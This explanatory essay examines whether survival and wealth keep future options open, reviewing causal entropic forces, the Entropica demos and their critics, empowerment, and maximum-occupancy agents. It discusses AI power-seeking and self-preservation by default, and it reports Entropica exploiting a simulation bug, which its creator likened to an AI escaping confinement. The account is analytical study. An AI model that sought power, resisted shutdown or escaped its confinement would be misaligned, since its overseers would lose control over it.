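# Survival and Wealth as Ways of Keeping Future Options Open

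## How staying alive and having money keep options open

In philosophy, economics and computer science, an *agent* is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a program. Staying alive and having money help an agent achieve almost any goal. A much bolder idea is that a system that only keeps its future choices open will behave as if it had goals. In his November 2013 TEDx talk, *An equation for intelligence*, the physicist and computer scientist Alex Wissner-Gross showed a video of a program called Entropica trading a simulated stock. As the price moved up and down within a range, the program bought low and sold high, and its holdings grew exponentially. The video's narrator said that nobody had instructed the program to make money.

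A trader may buy low and sell high because a drive to keep options open produces goals. Or the goals may come first, and options may matter only to an agent that already wants something. Agents may also often leave useful things alone, or a trader may look purposeful only because the careless ones have gone broke.

An agent's *option set* is everything it can still bring about. A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake. Something has *instrumental value* when it helps to get something else, as a train ticket does for a person who wants to see her sister. An *explicit goal* is an outcome that a designer specified for a system, or that the system itself represents as its aim. *Goal-directed behaviour* is a weaker notion, meaning behaviour that an observer can predict well by assuming that the system pursues some outcome, whether or not the system represents one. A seedling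 growing towards the light shows goal-directed behaviour in this sense.

According to the narrator, Entropica's trading was goal-directed, although the program had no explicit goal of profit. The narrator said it was instead designed to maximise long-term entropy, which here means roughly the variety of futures open to the system. Surprisingly, increasing this variety looked very much like trading for gain.

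An *absorbing state* is one that a system never leaves after entering it. Death is one example, and bankruptcy is another in any model where a bankrupt trader cannot trade again. An agent's *horizon* is how far ahead it looks when it weighs its possible futures.

### What survival adds

Suppose an agent can go left or right at every step. If it lives for three steps, it can produce 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 different sequences of actions. If it dies after the first step, it can produce only 2, left or right. Each extra step of life doubles the number of possible sequences, so an agent that lives for ten steps can produce 1,024.

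The size of this gap depends on how far ahead the agent looks. An agent that looks only one step ahead counts 2 sequences whether or not it will die right after that step, so the count gives it no reason to avoid dying. Looking two steps ahead, it counts 4 sequences if it survives and 2 if it dies after the first step. With three steps, the counts are 8 and 2. Any argument that a preference for more options leads to self-preservation therefore works only if the agent looks past the point at which it might die.

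Sequences are a crude stand-in for the option set, since two of them may lead to the same place (left then right, and right then left). In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) uses outcomes instead. Each plan an agent might follow gives some probability to each possible final outcome, and Tarsney calls this spread of probabilities a lottery. The agent chooses from the set of lotteries that its possible plans would yield. A dead agent has only one plan, doing nothing, and so only one lottery. A living agent could usually get that same lottery by doing nothing, and it can get others as well. In that case, survival adds lotteries to the set without removing any.

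Tarsney admits that this involves "a modicum of idealization". The idealization fails, for example, when someone holds a life-insurance policy that expires at midnight. If he dies this evening, the insurer pays his family. If he lives, doing nothing tomorrow will not bring about that payment. Staying alive leaves him with far more options tomorrow than dying would, but they do not include everything his death would have brought about.

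### What money adds

A shop stocks one each of three goods, priced at 2, 3 and 5 coins. A customer can leave with any combination she can afford, including nothing. There are eight combinations, or bundles, and the number she can afford depends on how many coins she has.

| Coins in hand | Bundles within reach | What the last coins added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | buying nothing |
| 2 | 2 | the 2-coin good |
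| 3 | 3 | the 3-coin good |
| 5 | 5 | the 5-coin good, or the 2- and 3-coin goods together |
| 7 | 6 | the 2- and 5-coin goods together |
| 8 | 7 | the 3- and 5-coin goods together |
| 10 | 8 | all three goods |

After the tenth coin, more money adds no options, because she can already buy everything in the shop. Her options also grow unevenly before that, since the fourth, sixth and ninth coins don't let her buy any new bundle.

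A bigger set is also not always worth more to the person who has it. A customer who wants only the 2-coin good can buy it with her first two coins, and the remaining six bundles are of no use to her. The instrumental value of money therefore depends on what its owner wants, although the number of bundles she can buy is the same regardless.

Tarsney makes a stronger suggestion about money than about survival. More of an all-purpose resource such as money or energy can raise an agent's chance of success at whatever it sets out to do, so that its set of lotteries grows "in every direction" rather than only in some. He adds that this takes "quite a bit of idealization". The shop example shows why, since an eleventh coin there improves nobody's chances of anything. His suggestion fits better where there are many different prices, goods are divisible and there is always something more to buy.

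The idea that money keeps options open also fits better over a longer horizon. Suppose the shop restocks overnight, so a customer who lives until tomorrow can visit again with whatever she has left. If she starts with 10 coins, she can afford 37 different pairs of bundles, one bundle for each day. If she starts with 20, she can afford all 64, so the extra 10 coins, which add nothing on a single visit, now give her more options. But a customer who dies after the first visit has only 8 possibilities whether she starts with 10 coins or 20, so the extra coins don't help her. A customer who lives through both days without a coin has only 1 possibility, so the second day adds no options.

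### How survival and money differ

An agent must survive to use any other option, including those that money buys. Its chance of surviving can be higher or lower, but in the end it either survives or doesn't. Wealth varies by degree, so a trader who loses half her money still has many options and may win the money back. Losing all of it is permanent only where the rules make it so. In a model without credit or wages, a trader with no money can never trade again, but a real person who goes bankrupt can usually find work, borrow from a relative or accept a gift.

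An agent can also store money and exchange it. A customer who does not spend her coins on Monday can decide on Tuesday what to buy with them, but she cannot save an hour of Monday for later. Money does, however, depend on other people for its value. A castaway with a chest of banknotes is no better off than one without, while being alive is worth as much on the island as off it.

Money helps an agent stay alive by paying for food, medicine and a safer car, and staying alive lets the agent keep earning. Suppose the 2-coin good in the shop is a meal that the customer must eat to survive. With 3 coins she can afford three bundles, but only one includes the meal. With 5 coins two of the bundles she can afford include it, and with 10 coins four do. If she wants to survive, she therefore has only one option with 3 coins, while more money leaves her a choice even after she has paid for the meal.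 Seeking or having money can also endanger survival, since some people take dangerous jobs for the pay and kidnappers target the rich.

### Cohen on money and freedom

The Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen's argument in *Freedom and Money*, which grew out of a 1998 lecture in memory of Isaiah Berlin, centers on the fact that money works only through other people. Berlin had made famous the idea of *negative liberty*, the absence of obstacles that other people put in one's way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) compares it to how many doors are open. Berlin thought that a man too poor to use his legal rights still has the liberty they confer and lacks only the means to exercise it. The American philosopher John Rawls similarly held that poverty reduces the worth of a person's liberty but not the liberty itself.

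Cohen accepted, for the sake of argument, that freedom is the absence of interference by others, but he denied that lacking money is merely lacking means. In his example, a woman cannot afford the train fare to visit her sister in Glasgow. She is physically able to board the train, but the railway staff will stop her or put her off. Staff at Selfridge's, the London department store, will likewise stop someone who tries to leave with a sweater they haven't paid for. Paying prevents this interference. People without money are therefore liable to interference, which is a lack of freedom on Berlin's own definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many theorists of negative liberty also reject Berlin's treatment of poverty as a kind of inability.

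Cohen imagined a society without money, in which the state issues each person tickets listing the combinations of actions she may perform. He argued that a sum of money is in effect a very general ticket. In the shop, five coins work as a ticket to take nothing, any one of the three goods, or the 2-coin and 3-coin goods together, and armed force backs the exclusion of every other combination. Money is neither always enough nor always necessary, since a shop may refuse to sell to a customer who has it or give a sweater to a customer who doesn't. Cohen thought such cases too rare to matter much. The chance that the railway will one day give the woman a free ride does not noticeably improve her prospects of reaching Glasgow.

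In *Freedom, liberty, and property* (1997), Jonathan Wolff proposed using two words in place of the disputed one. As Cohen reports it, "liberty" would mean that an action is permissible, and "freedom" that it is a real possibility. No law forbids the woman to travel to Glasgow, so she is at liberty to go, but she is not free to. Cohen's opponents would then be right about liberty and Cohen right about freedom. Wolff also gave reasons for valuing a permission one cannot use: it lets other people live in varied ways, it may benefit people one cares about, and one may be able to use it later.

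Cohen replied that each of these reasons values the permission for the sake of what someone can actually do, either another person now or oneself in the future. He accepted that permission alone matters in a different way, because he thought a state that forbade him to visit Australia would insult him even if he had neither the money nor the wish to go.

When counting options, it doesn't matter much who is using the word "freedom" correctly. An option set contains what an agent can actually bring about, which is Wolff's "freedom", so the woman without a fare does not have Glasgow in hers. Cohen's argument is useful because it explains how money enlarges an option set. Muscles and brains add to what an agent can do unaided, while money changes what other people will do in response. Buyers therefore compete. As Cohen observes of airline seats, a seat for one passenger is a seat that somebody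 else does not get, so money can enlarge one person's options while shrinking another's, which staying alive does not generally do.

### Value, behaviour and origin

The counting so far supports a *value claim*: survival and wealth are useful for most goals. The stronger *behaviour claim* is that agents will therefore usually pursue them. People easily treat the first claim as if it established the second, and the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds this error in a widely used definition of convergent instrumental goals, which are means useful for a wide range of final goals. He uses himself as a counterexample. Money would help him with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law, which a table of affordable bundles leaves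 out.

Besides scruples, trade-offs between options are also an obstacle. Tarsney is more sympathetic to the value claim than Thorstad is to the arguments people build on it, but he too doubts how much behaviour it can predict. Most real choices open some options and close others. Someone who pursues great power may have to give up a quiet private life, so neither choice keeps open every option that the other does. Predicting which one an agent will choose therefore requires knowing something about what it wants.

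The *origin claim* reverses the usual order by holding that a drive for options comes first, and that goals and intelligence arise from it. Wissner-Gross said in his talk that goal seeking "emerges directly from a long term drive" to increase future freedom of action. He compared a goal such as winning a chess game to a tunnel, where a traveller accepts a narrow passage now because it leads to many more destinations. In his example, an investor similarly gives up ready cash today to be wealthier over the long term.

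These claims need different kinds of evidence. Arithmetic and some plain facts about what goals require can support much of the value claim. The behaviour claim needs observations of agents that had a real alternative to staying alive or getting richer. The origin claim needs a system that starts with only a drive for options and then acquires goals. Even a clear success would show only that goals *can* arise this way, not how people or animals came by theirs. An agent's evident attachment to its own life is also weak evidence for the origin claim, because the agent may want to survive for the sake of a goal it already has, as when a man looks both ways before crossing the road because he wants to get home for dinner.

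## The claim that seeking options produces goals: causal entropic forces

In April 2013, seven months before his talk, Wissner-Gross and the mathematician Cameron Freer published the physics behind it in *Causal Entropic Forces*. They added one force to simple simulated objects such as discs and carts. The force always pushed towards states from which a greater variety of futures was open. Some of the objects then did things that looked like balancing, using a tool and cooperating.

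In his talk, Wissner-Gross motivated the project with a thought experiment in which aliens who know nothing about life on Earth watch the planet through telescopes for billions of years. Asteroids keep hitting it until about the year 2000, after which those on a collision course swerve away or blow up. People would explain this by saying that they want to live. The aliens don't have that explanation, so they need a physical theory of why the impacts stopped. Such a theory would explain goal-directed behaviour without assuming any goals, as the origin claim requires.

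### Path entropy and the force

A stretched rubber band pulls back mainly because its long molecules have far more crumpled arrangements than straight ones, so random jostling carries them towards the crumpled ones without any preference on their part. Physicists call this kind of pull an *entropic force* and write it as F = T∇S. Here T is temperature and S is entropy, which measures how many arrangements are available and how evenly probability spreads over them. The gradient, ∇S, gives the direction in which S rises fastest and how steeply it rises.

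Wissner-Gross and Freer kept this equation but counted paths instead of arrangements. A path is one complete course that a system could take from its present state until the horizon, which they write as τ (tau). If the number of paths is limited, the *path entropy* of the present state is

S = −k Σ p ln p

where p is the probability of each path, Σ adds up the results for all the paths, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which only sets the units. The paper deals with continuous motion, so it has an integral in place of the sum.

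An agent that goes left or right at random three times has eight equally likely paths. With k set to 1, its path entropy is ln 8, or about 2.08. If it takes one of those paths 93 percent of the time and each of the others 1 percent of the time, its path entropy falls to about 0.39, which is less than the 0.69 of a single coin toss. A count of possible paths would give eight in both cases.

In the talk, the equation became F = T∇S, with a subscript τ on the S. F is the push on the system. T sets the strength of that push, so doubling T doubles F, and it no longer has anything to do with heat. If path entropy is higher a little to the right of an object, F points to the right. T and τ are the only free parameters.

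According to the paper, the force vanishes in three limits. The first is translational symmetry, where the system behaves the same way everywhere. For example, every point on an endless empty plain has the same futures, so no direction is better than another. The force also vanishes as the horizon shrinks to zero, because there are then no futures to compare. Finally, it vanishes if the system and its environment are deterministic. Each state then leads to one path with probability 1, and since ln 1 is 0, path entropy is zero everywhere.

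Randomness is therefore necessary but not enough to produce the force. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) treats the idea as an assumption about what an observer knows, that all of an agent's available future paths are equally likely. Suppose the left branch of a fork leads to one path and the right branch to three. On that assumption, the agent goes right three times out of four, whereas a walker who tosses a coin at the fork goes right only half the time. The extra bias to the right has to come from something other than the coin toss, and Wissner-Gross and Freer added this kind of bias to their simulations themselves.

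### Estimating the force by sampling futures

Even one particle has too many possible paths to list, so a computer estimates the force from a sample. It runs a model of the system forward from the present state to the horizon many times, with different random pushes each time. To get the force, it averages the directions of the first pushes, weighting each by the diversity of the long-term paths it makes reachable.

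Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza (2017), in *Intelligence of agents produces a structural phase transition in collective behaviour*, used a version simple enough to calculate by hand. They measured how widely the points on each sampled path spread around their average position, then divided that spread by the average for all the sampled paths. They weighted each path's first push in proportion to the logarithm of that ratio.

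Suppose a particle sits near the left wall of a box and the computer samples four futures. Two start with a push of 1 to the left and have a spread of 1, because the wall limits them. The other two start with a push of 1 to the right and have a spread of 3. The average spread is 2. Each rightward path scores ln(3/2), or 0.41, and contributes that much to the right. Each leftward path scores ln(1/2), or −0.69, and because both the score and the push are negative, it contributes 0.69 to the right. The average contribution is 0.55 to the right, which the computer multiplies by the chosen strength to get the force. If all four paths had the same spread, the force would be zero.

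Hornischer and colleagues applied this method to as many as 800 discs moving on a flat surface. Sampling longer paths seemed to create order. When the paths were shorter than a disc's diameter, the discs stayed scattered at random. When the paths were about three diameters long, the discs formed short chains, and at about eleven diameters they formed a pattern of cells.

Order of this kind is weak evidence of looking ahead, though. In *Entropically Driven Agents*, Andrecut (2025) simulated grid walkers that sensed only the neighbouring cells and did not look ahead. Each walker moved at random into an empty cell and stopped whenever it touched at least two others. They too joined into long chains, which spanned the grid once walkers filled about 46 percent of the cells, compared with about 59 percent for cells filled at random and left alone. The stopping rule probably explains much of this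 result.

Sampling also requires a model that can simulate the world forward in time. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that agents could use learned models. The force equation does not provide one, and learning one would take much of what people normally call intelligence.

### The four simulations

Wissner-Gross and Freer began with a particle in a two-dimensional box. They applied the force to its motion in both directions, and it moved to the centre, the farthest point from the walls. With random jostling alone, the particle's average position would have drifted towards the centre, but its most likely position would have stayed where it started.

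The next example was a cart with a pole hanging from it. The researchers applied the force only to the cart, which swung the pole up and kept it upright. An upright pole has more options than a hanging one, even though it is always about to fall, because the cart can easily send it to any other angle, while lifting a hanging pole takes energy. Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013) explains that keeping the pole up also preserves the futures in which the cart lets it drop. Spinning the pole continuously would reach every angle too, but Wissner-Gross and Freer argue that it would favour one direction of rotation and so make the pole's motion less varied.

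Wissner-Gross and Freer modelled the third system on tests of tool use in chimpanzees and crows. A large disc stood for the animal, and a small disc outside a narrow tube stood for a possible tool. Another small disc sat inside the tube, which the large disc was too big to enter. The force acted only on the large disc. The large disc knocked the tool disc into the tube, where it hit the other small disc and set it loose. The large disc could then push the freed disc around, which they describe as "a sort of 'play'".

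The last simulation was based on experiments in which two chimpanzees, rooks or elephants must pull both ends of a rope together to get something. Two discs sat in separate compartments, and the force on each was calculated independently. Each compartment also held a light disc that served as a handle. A string joined the two handles and ran around a movable bar that held a target disc out of reach. Pulling both ends together moved the target much more strongly than pulling one end or pulling at different times. The two discs started in uneven positions, so they had to coordinate when they began. They lined up, pushed both handles down together and brought the target within reach.

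Interesting behaviour appeared in all four systems under two conditions. The force had to be strong enough to overcome the system's own energies, such as the energy needed to lift the pole. The horizon also had to be longer than the system's natural timescale, which for the pole was the time it would take to swing through half a circle under gravity. A shorter horizon might exclude the futures an upright pole makes possible.

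These results are the best evidence for the claim that seeking options produces goals. The same equation drove every system, and no term in it rewarded an upright pole or a freed disc. In three of the four cases, the force also acted on one object indirectly by moving another. Wissner-Gross and Freer believed that no simple physical process had previously completed standard animal-cognition tests like the last two.

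In an interview for io9's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, Wissner-Gross also offered a reason why living things might behave this way. He said that some environmental changes come too fast for natural selection to keep up, but an organism that models its surroundings and keeps its future options open could adapt within its own lifetime. The simulations had no reproduction or inheritance, so they don't test this part of the theory.

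### The trading demonstration

Entropica's stock trading appears only in the video, not among the paper's four systems. The video also shows Entropica playing pong against itself, keeping a social network connected and guiding a fleet of ships through the Panama Canal. The narrator says it traded a "simulated range traded stock" and predicts broad uses in finance and insurance. He does not mention how the price moved within its range, how far ahead the program looked, what trading cost or how another strategy would have performed.

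A plausible explanation is that money in this simulation worked like distance from the walls in the box. A trader with more money can hold more kinds of positions, and one with none may have no moves left, so path entropy would tend to rise with wealth. When the price is near the bottom of its range, it rises in most sampled futures, so buying tends to increase wealth. This only works if the trader's model includes the range. If the model treated a fall as just as likely as a rise, buying at a low price would have no such advantage.

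The range also makes it unusually easy to profit in this market, because the price always comes back and anyone can buy near the bottom and wait. In the blog post *Stuck in the middle again*, the science writer Philip Ball (2013) asked whether Entropica had really made money or had just done reasonably well in a simple simulation of a stock market. The narrator's word "simulated" supports the second reading, although he says earlier in the video that the program could "earn money trading stocks".

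Wissner-Gross and Freer mention wealth only once, near the end of the paper, where they suggest that their results offer a new physical definition of it based on causal entropy. They do not develop the definition, but on a natural reading, a person's wealth would be the variety of futures open to them, so good health would count as wealth too. An eleventh coin would not make the shop's one-day customer any richer, because ten already buy everything. If she could return after the shop restocked, the extra coin would make her slightly richer by raising the number of possible pairs of purchases from 37 to 39.

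This definition would also make the trading result less interesting. If wealth means having many possible futures, a system that seeks many possible futures seeks wealth by definition. The result is a discovery only if wealth means money and the program had no instruction to collect it.

### Goals as tunnels

Wissner-Gross compares a goal to a tunnel, which explains how a system that seeks options could accept fewer of them for a while. Suppose an agent stands in a small room where it can make any of three moves at every step. A tunnel leads to a large hall with ten possible moves at every step. Crossing the tunnel takes two steps, during which the agent can only go forward, and the entrance is about to close. The number of possible futures depends on how far ahead the agent looks.

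| Steps ahead | Futures if it stays in the room | Futures if it enters the tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 27 | 10 |
| 4 | 81 | 100 |
| 5 | 243 | 1,000 |

An agent that looks three steps ahead stays in the room, while one that looks four steps ahead enters the tunnel. An observer could predict the second agent well by assuming that it wants to reach the hall, so its behaviour is goal-directed even though nobody told it to go there. Likewise, Wissner-Gross's investor gains options by locking up money for two years only if the investor's horizon extends beyond those two years.

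The comparison works well for goals that lead on to something else, such as learning to read or saving for a house, but it works less well when a man gives his savings to his daughter and asks for nothing back. The gift leaves him with fewer options, and a longer horizon would not necessarily restore them. Explaining the gift would require counting his daughter's futures as well as his own, and the theory does not explain why he should count hers rather than a stranger's.

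One of Wissner-Gross's examples also has a goal built into it. He told io9 that the best Go programs choose the move that "preserves the greatest fraction of possible wins". Such a program counts wins, so someone has already specified which futures are good. A program designed only to make the game long and varied might avoid winning, since a win ends the game.

### Whether the force is really zero

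Hilbert Kappen, a physicist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, raised a more basic problem in *Comment* (2013). He argued that path entropy, as the paper defines it, could not have produced the reported behaviour. If time moves in small steps, the entropy of a path is the sum of the uncertainty that each step adds. When the random jostling is equally strong everywhere, each step adds the same uncertainty. Gravity may change where a path goes, but not this sum. Every starting point therefore has the same path entropy, so the force is zero. Kappen wrote that all of the paper's examples have this kind of jostling.

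Walls don't solve the problem unless hitting them is fatal. Suppose a walker in a corridor of five cells tosses a coin at every step to decide whether to go left or right. If the end walls kill her, the number of two-step sequences she can complete from each cell is 2, 3, 4, 3 and 2. The middle cell has the most, so a preference for more futures would push her towards it. If the walls bounce her back, she can complete four sequences from every cell, so the middle has no advantage.

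Kappen accepted that walls could create a force if they absorbed whatever hit them. But he pointed out that Wissner-Gross and Freer describe the collisions as elastic, so objects bounce off the walls. Each bounced path is then the mirror image of one that would have carried on, and the total stays the same. The paper's derivation does give zero probability to paths that leave the allowed region, but that fits either kind of wall, since an absorbing wall ends a path and an elastic wall turns it back.

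The claim that seeking options produces goals depends heavily on which kind of wall the simulation has. If the walls end paths, hitting one amounts to death, and the particle's move to the centre is a form of self-preservation that follows from the rules about what is fatal. Kappen said that the behaviour would then come entirely from the interaction with the walls. A preference for open futures could still explain why the particle avoids the walls, but only after someone had decided that paths end there.

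Kappen also allowed that his argument may fail when some of the system's variables are hidden. He thought this exception might apply to the tool and cooperation puzzles, but not to the box or the pole. Even for the puzzles it looks doubtful, because the original paper says that path diversity covers all of the system's degrees of freedom. Because path entropy becomes infinite in continuous time, Kappen proposed comparing the system's paths with those of a reference system instead. That comparison can produce a force, but its size and direction depend on the choice of reference system, which the original paper doesn't specify.

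Simulations can also avoid Kappen's result by using a slightly different measure from path entropy as Wissner-Gross and Freer define it. Hornischer and colleagues used a measure of spread that is smaller for a path that keeps bouncing off a nearby wall, even if that path is just as unpredictable as any other. A particle that follows their rule would move towards open space because the rule favours room to move, not path entropy.

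An independent reproduction of the box experiment would help settle the matter. One hobbyist's attempt, listed as Ecosyste.ms' *Causal Entropic Forces*, did not reliably reproduce the published result, and in one of its diagrams the force pointed the wrong way. The programmer blamed an error in the code, so the attempt is weak evidence for or against the published result.

### Made-up physics and labelled discs

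The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised the work in the *New Yorker* on 6 May 2013. Davis's *Writings for a general audience* lists their article as *A Grand Unified Theory of Everything*, which echoes Wissner-Gross's remark to Inside Science that he and his colleagues viewed the work as "a grand unified theory of intelligence". According to Ball, one of Marcus and Davis's complaints was that the physics was made up, since real particles do not look ahead and steer towards varied futures.

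Ball defended the paper on this point. He wrote that physicists often ask what would happen if a system obeyed an invented rule, and learn from the answer. Davis attributed the dispute partly to a difference between fields. Physicists may admire one short equation that yields something like elementary intelligence, while he and Marcus looked for explanatory or computational power and cared little about simplicity. Ball moved closer to the critics after watching the Entropica video. He still found the paper interesting and soberly presented, but thought the video "rather over the top" and saw little evidence for its larger claims.

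Ball's defence justifies the paper as an exploration of what an unusual force would do, but not the stronger idea that purpose appears by itself in ordinary matter. The discs used tools because two researchers had given them a force that ordinary discs lack. An animal would need a brain that had the same effect as that force, and the simulations do not show that any animal has one.

A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *[LINK] Causal Entropic Forces*, objected to how Wissner-Gross described the tool-use puzzle. The commenter argued that anyone could run a simulation, see where the discs ended up and only then call them a hand, a tool and a piece of food to make the result look like something a clever creature would want. Another participant said researchers had already spent years on an essentially identical idea called empowerment, which measures how much information an agent's actions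 can send to its own future observations.

The charge of labelling after the fact is only partly fair. Wissner-Gross and Freer based the layout on existing animal experiments, and they called the disc in the tube "an object of interest" rather than food. But the comparison with a crow is still loose, because a hungry crow wants the food and would leave a pebble in the tube. The large disc is pushed to free anything that can move, since a loose object adds to the variety of possible futures. A better test would put two objects in separate tubes, only one of them useful to an animal, and check whether the disc freed one more readily than the other. If the paper's explanation is right, the object's usefulness to an animal should make no difference.

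The same commenter argued that any program built to maximise some quantity will solve some problems, and that much of the intelligence lies in choosing the right quantity beforehand. Wissner-Gross told Inside Science that Entropica "actually self-determines what its own objective is". Both descriptions partly fit the simulations. The designers specified that the system should move towards more varied futures, but not that it should hold the pole upright, so the upright pole is a good example of a new intermediate goal.

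Entropica's results could stray far from what its designers intended. In an earlier experiment with a pogo stick, Wissner-Gross told io9, it found a way of pushing up and down that broke the simulation. He compared this to an AI escaping from confinement to gain more freedom of action. But the program might equally have been exploiting a bug because doing so raised its score.

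## Staying alive without a reward: empowerment and maximum occupancy

Path entropy, the quantity behind Wissner-Gross and Freer's force, counts possible futures whether the agent or chance would bring them about. Two other theories of behaviour without reward put more weight on what the agent does. *Empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures how many outcomes an agent can control. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) proposes the *maximum occupancy principle*, that agents act to keep visiting as many varied actions and states as possible. Simulated agents of both kinds avoid death and look for food without being rewarded for either.

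### Empowerment

Empowerment is the most information that an agent's actions can send to its later observations. Engineers call such a maximum the *capacity* of a channel. For example, suppose an agent can send messages to its future self only by moving, and will later see where it is but not remember how it got there. If five moves lead to five different places, a single move can carry any one of five messages, which is log₂ 5, or about 2.32, bits of information.

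If A is the agent's action and S′ is the state that follows, the empowerment of the present state is

max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′|A)

and H is entropy in bits. The first term, as Kiefer (2025) explains in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, measures the variety of possible outcomes. The second measures how uncertain the outcome remains to someone who knows the action, so subtracting it leaves only the variety that the agent controls. The maximum is over all the ways of dividing probability among the actions. When every action has a certain result, the second term is zero and empowerment is simply the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach.

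Suppose an agent on a large grid can move up, down, left or right, or stay put. If it walks into a wall, it stays where it is.

| Position | Cells it can reach in one step | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Away from the walls | 5 | 2.32 |
| Against one wall | 4 | 2.00 |
| In a corner | 3 | 1.58 |
| Dead | 1 | 0 |

The definition needs a maximum because choosing evenly among actions doesn't always send the most information. In the corner, three of the five actions leave the agent in the same cell, so an agent that chose evenly would send only 1.37 bits. It can send 1.58 bits by making the three reachable cells equally likely.

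Empowerment is lower when actions are unreliable. If an agent can step left or right but slips the wrong way one time in ten, its empowerment is 0.53 bits instead of 1. If it lands left or right at random regardless of which step it chooses, its empowerment is zero.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv considered sequences of several actions and looked only at the state where each sequence ended. Over two steps, the agent on the grid has 25 possible sequences. These lead to 13 different cells in the open, which gives 3.70 bits, and to six in a corner, which gives 2.58 bits. With a longer horizon, walls lower the score from further away. A cell next to the outermost row scores the same as the middle of the grid over one step, but slightly less over two.

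These calculations only score a state. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) points out that the action probabilities that achieve the maximum do not predict what the agent will do there. To choose its actions, the agent needs a further rule, usually to move to the nearby state with the highest empowerment. *Decentralized Traffic Flow Optimization Through Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) proposes this rule to ease congestion. On the grid, an agent following it leaves the corner and does not step into a fatal cell when it has a safe one beside it.

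The score also depends on whether it is calculated from the true effects of the agent's actions or from the agent's beliefs about those effects. *Active Inference* (2026) calls the first objective empowerment and the second subjective empowerment. A prisoner who doesn't know that his cell door is unlocked has more objective than subjective empowerment.

### The maximum occupancy principle

Many theories treat movement as a means of getting rewards such as food. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues reverse this, so that food matters because it lets an agent go on moving. They give each state s the value

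V(s) = E Σ γᵗ [α H(A|sₜ) + β H(S′|sₜ, aₜ)]

where t counts steps from now and E takes the average over everything that might happen. H(A|s) is the entropy of the agent's choice of action, so it is high when the agent varies what it does. H(S′|s, a) is the unpredictability of what follows an action. The weights α and β set how much each kind of variety counts, and most of the experiments use α = 1 and β = 0, so that only variety in the agent's own actions matters. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less.

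Suppose an agent always has four actions and chooses evenly among them. The theory uses natural logarithms, so each choice has an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39. With a discount of 0.9, living forever is worth 1.39 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), or 13.9. An agent that dies after one step gets only 1.39, because death is an absorbing state with a single action, staying dead, and ln 1 is 0. The gap between living forever and dying after one step depends on the horizon, as it did when we counted sequences of moves. With a discount of 0.5, living forever is worth only 2.77.

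Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also worked out how such an agent should choose. If each action has only one possible result and the agent values only variety in its actions, it should take each action with probability proportional to e^(γV), where V is the value of the state the action leads to. If three of the four actions lead to the endless life above and the fourth is fatal, the agent takes the fatal one about once in 786,000 choices.

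By the same arithmetic, an agent can do better by seeking food. Suppose it will starve after three steps unless it walks straight to a meal that would keep it alive for good. The walk leaves it no choice for three steps, so going is worth 0.9³ × 13.9, or 10.1. Wandering freely for three steps and then dying is worth 3.76. An agent that discounts the future more heavily, with a discount of 0.5, does better by wandering until it starves, because the walk is then worth 0.35 and wandering 2.43.

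The principle avoids Kappen's objection that path entropy is the same from every starting point, because the range of available actions depends on the agent's state. An agent beside a wall cannot choose to walk into it, and a dead agent has only one action.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues argue that entropy is the only sensible measure of how much of the space of paths an agent occupies. They require that rarer paths score higher, that the score change smoothly with probability, and that the score for a two-step path be the sum of the scores for its steps. Only a multiple of −ln p, where p is the path's probability, meets all these conditions. The proof gives no reason to think that animals or people try to maximise occupancy.

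### Agents that must eat to keep moving

Their first experiment used four connected rooms of 25 cells each, with food in one corner of every room. The agent could move in eight directions or stay put. Each step used one unit of energy, and the agent could store at most 100 units. Once it had none left, it could never move again.

Over runs of up to 50,000 steps, the occupancy agent entered all four rooms, and it visited every cell unless each meal supplied very little energy. When its energy was low, it stopped varying its route and headed for food. A random walker died before it had seen much of the arena. The occupancy agent ignored food most of the time when it could store a lot of energy, and ate much more often when it could store only a little. Shrinking the store had much the same effect as giving more weight to food in an agent with an explicit reward for eating.

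This is good evidence that a drive for varied action can make eating an intermediate goal. But the agent had a complete model of its world and calculated the best way to act from that, so it did not have to learn that food restores energy or that running out of energy is fatal.

In a second experiment, the agent was a mouse with a safe home and one source of food, and a cat chased it. The mouse often drew the cat around an obstacle, which left the food unguarded. It ran from the cat when it had plenty of energy but risked being caught when close to starving. The mouse behaved as if it wanted to eat and avoid being eaten, although its objective had no term for the cat.

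A simulated four-legged robot learned to act by trial and error. Its life ended if its body touched the ground or rose too high. Without any reward for walking, it learned to stand and walk about, and it sometimes jumped or spun. In a version with food, the robot started with 200 units of energy and used one at each step. When it started far from the food, it went straight there, then made random excursions after eating. The robot didn't need a ready-made model of the world to learn this, but it could die many times in training, which an animal can't.

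### Comparison with rewarded and empowered agents

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared the occupancy agents with agents that earned one point for every step they stayed alive. In the four rooms, the rewarded agent also got a tiny bonus for reaching food. It spent most of its time near one food source, while the occupancy agent roamed. The rewarded mouse circled the obstacle clockwise about 90 percent of the time, while the occupancy mouse went in each direction about equally often.

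In another test, the agent controlled a cart with a pole standing on it, and tilting the pole more than 36 degrees or driving the cart into the edge counted as death. The rewarded agent held the pole nearly upright, the safest position. The occupancy agent kept swinging it from side to side, which the researchers call dancing. Wissner-Gross and Freer's cart had swung its pole up and kept it upright.

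The rewarded agents roamed less, which is unsurprising because they earned nothing for roaming. In most of the tests, the researchers made these agents act at random part of the time (45 percent of the time in the four rooms) so that both kinds would live about equally long. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about which kind survives better, but it does show that an agent can vary its behaviour a great deal without dying sooner than a rewarded agent with that much randomness added.

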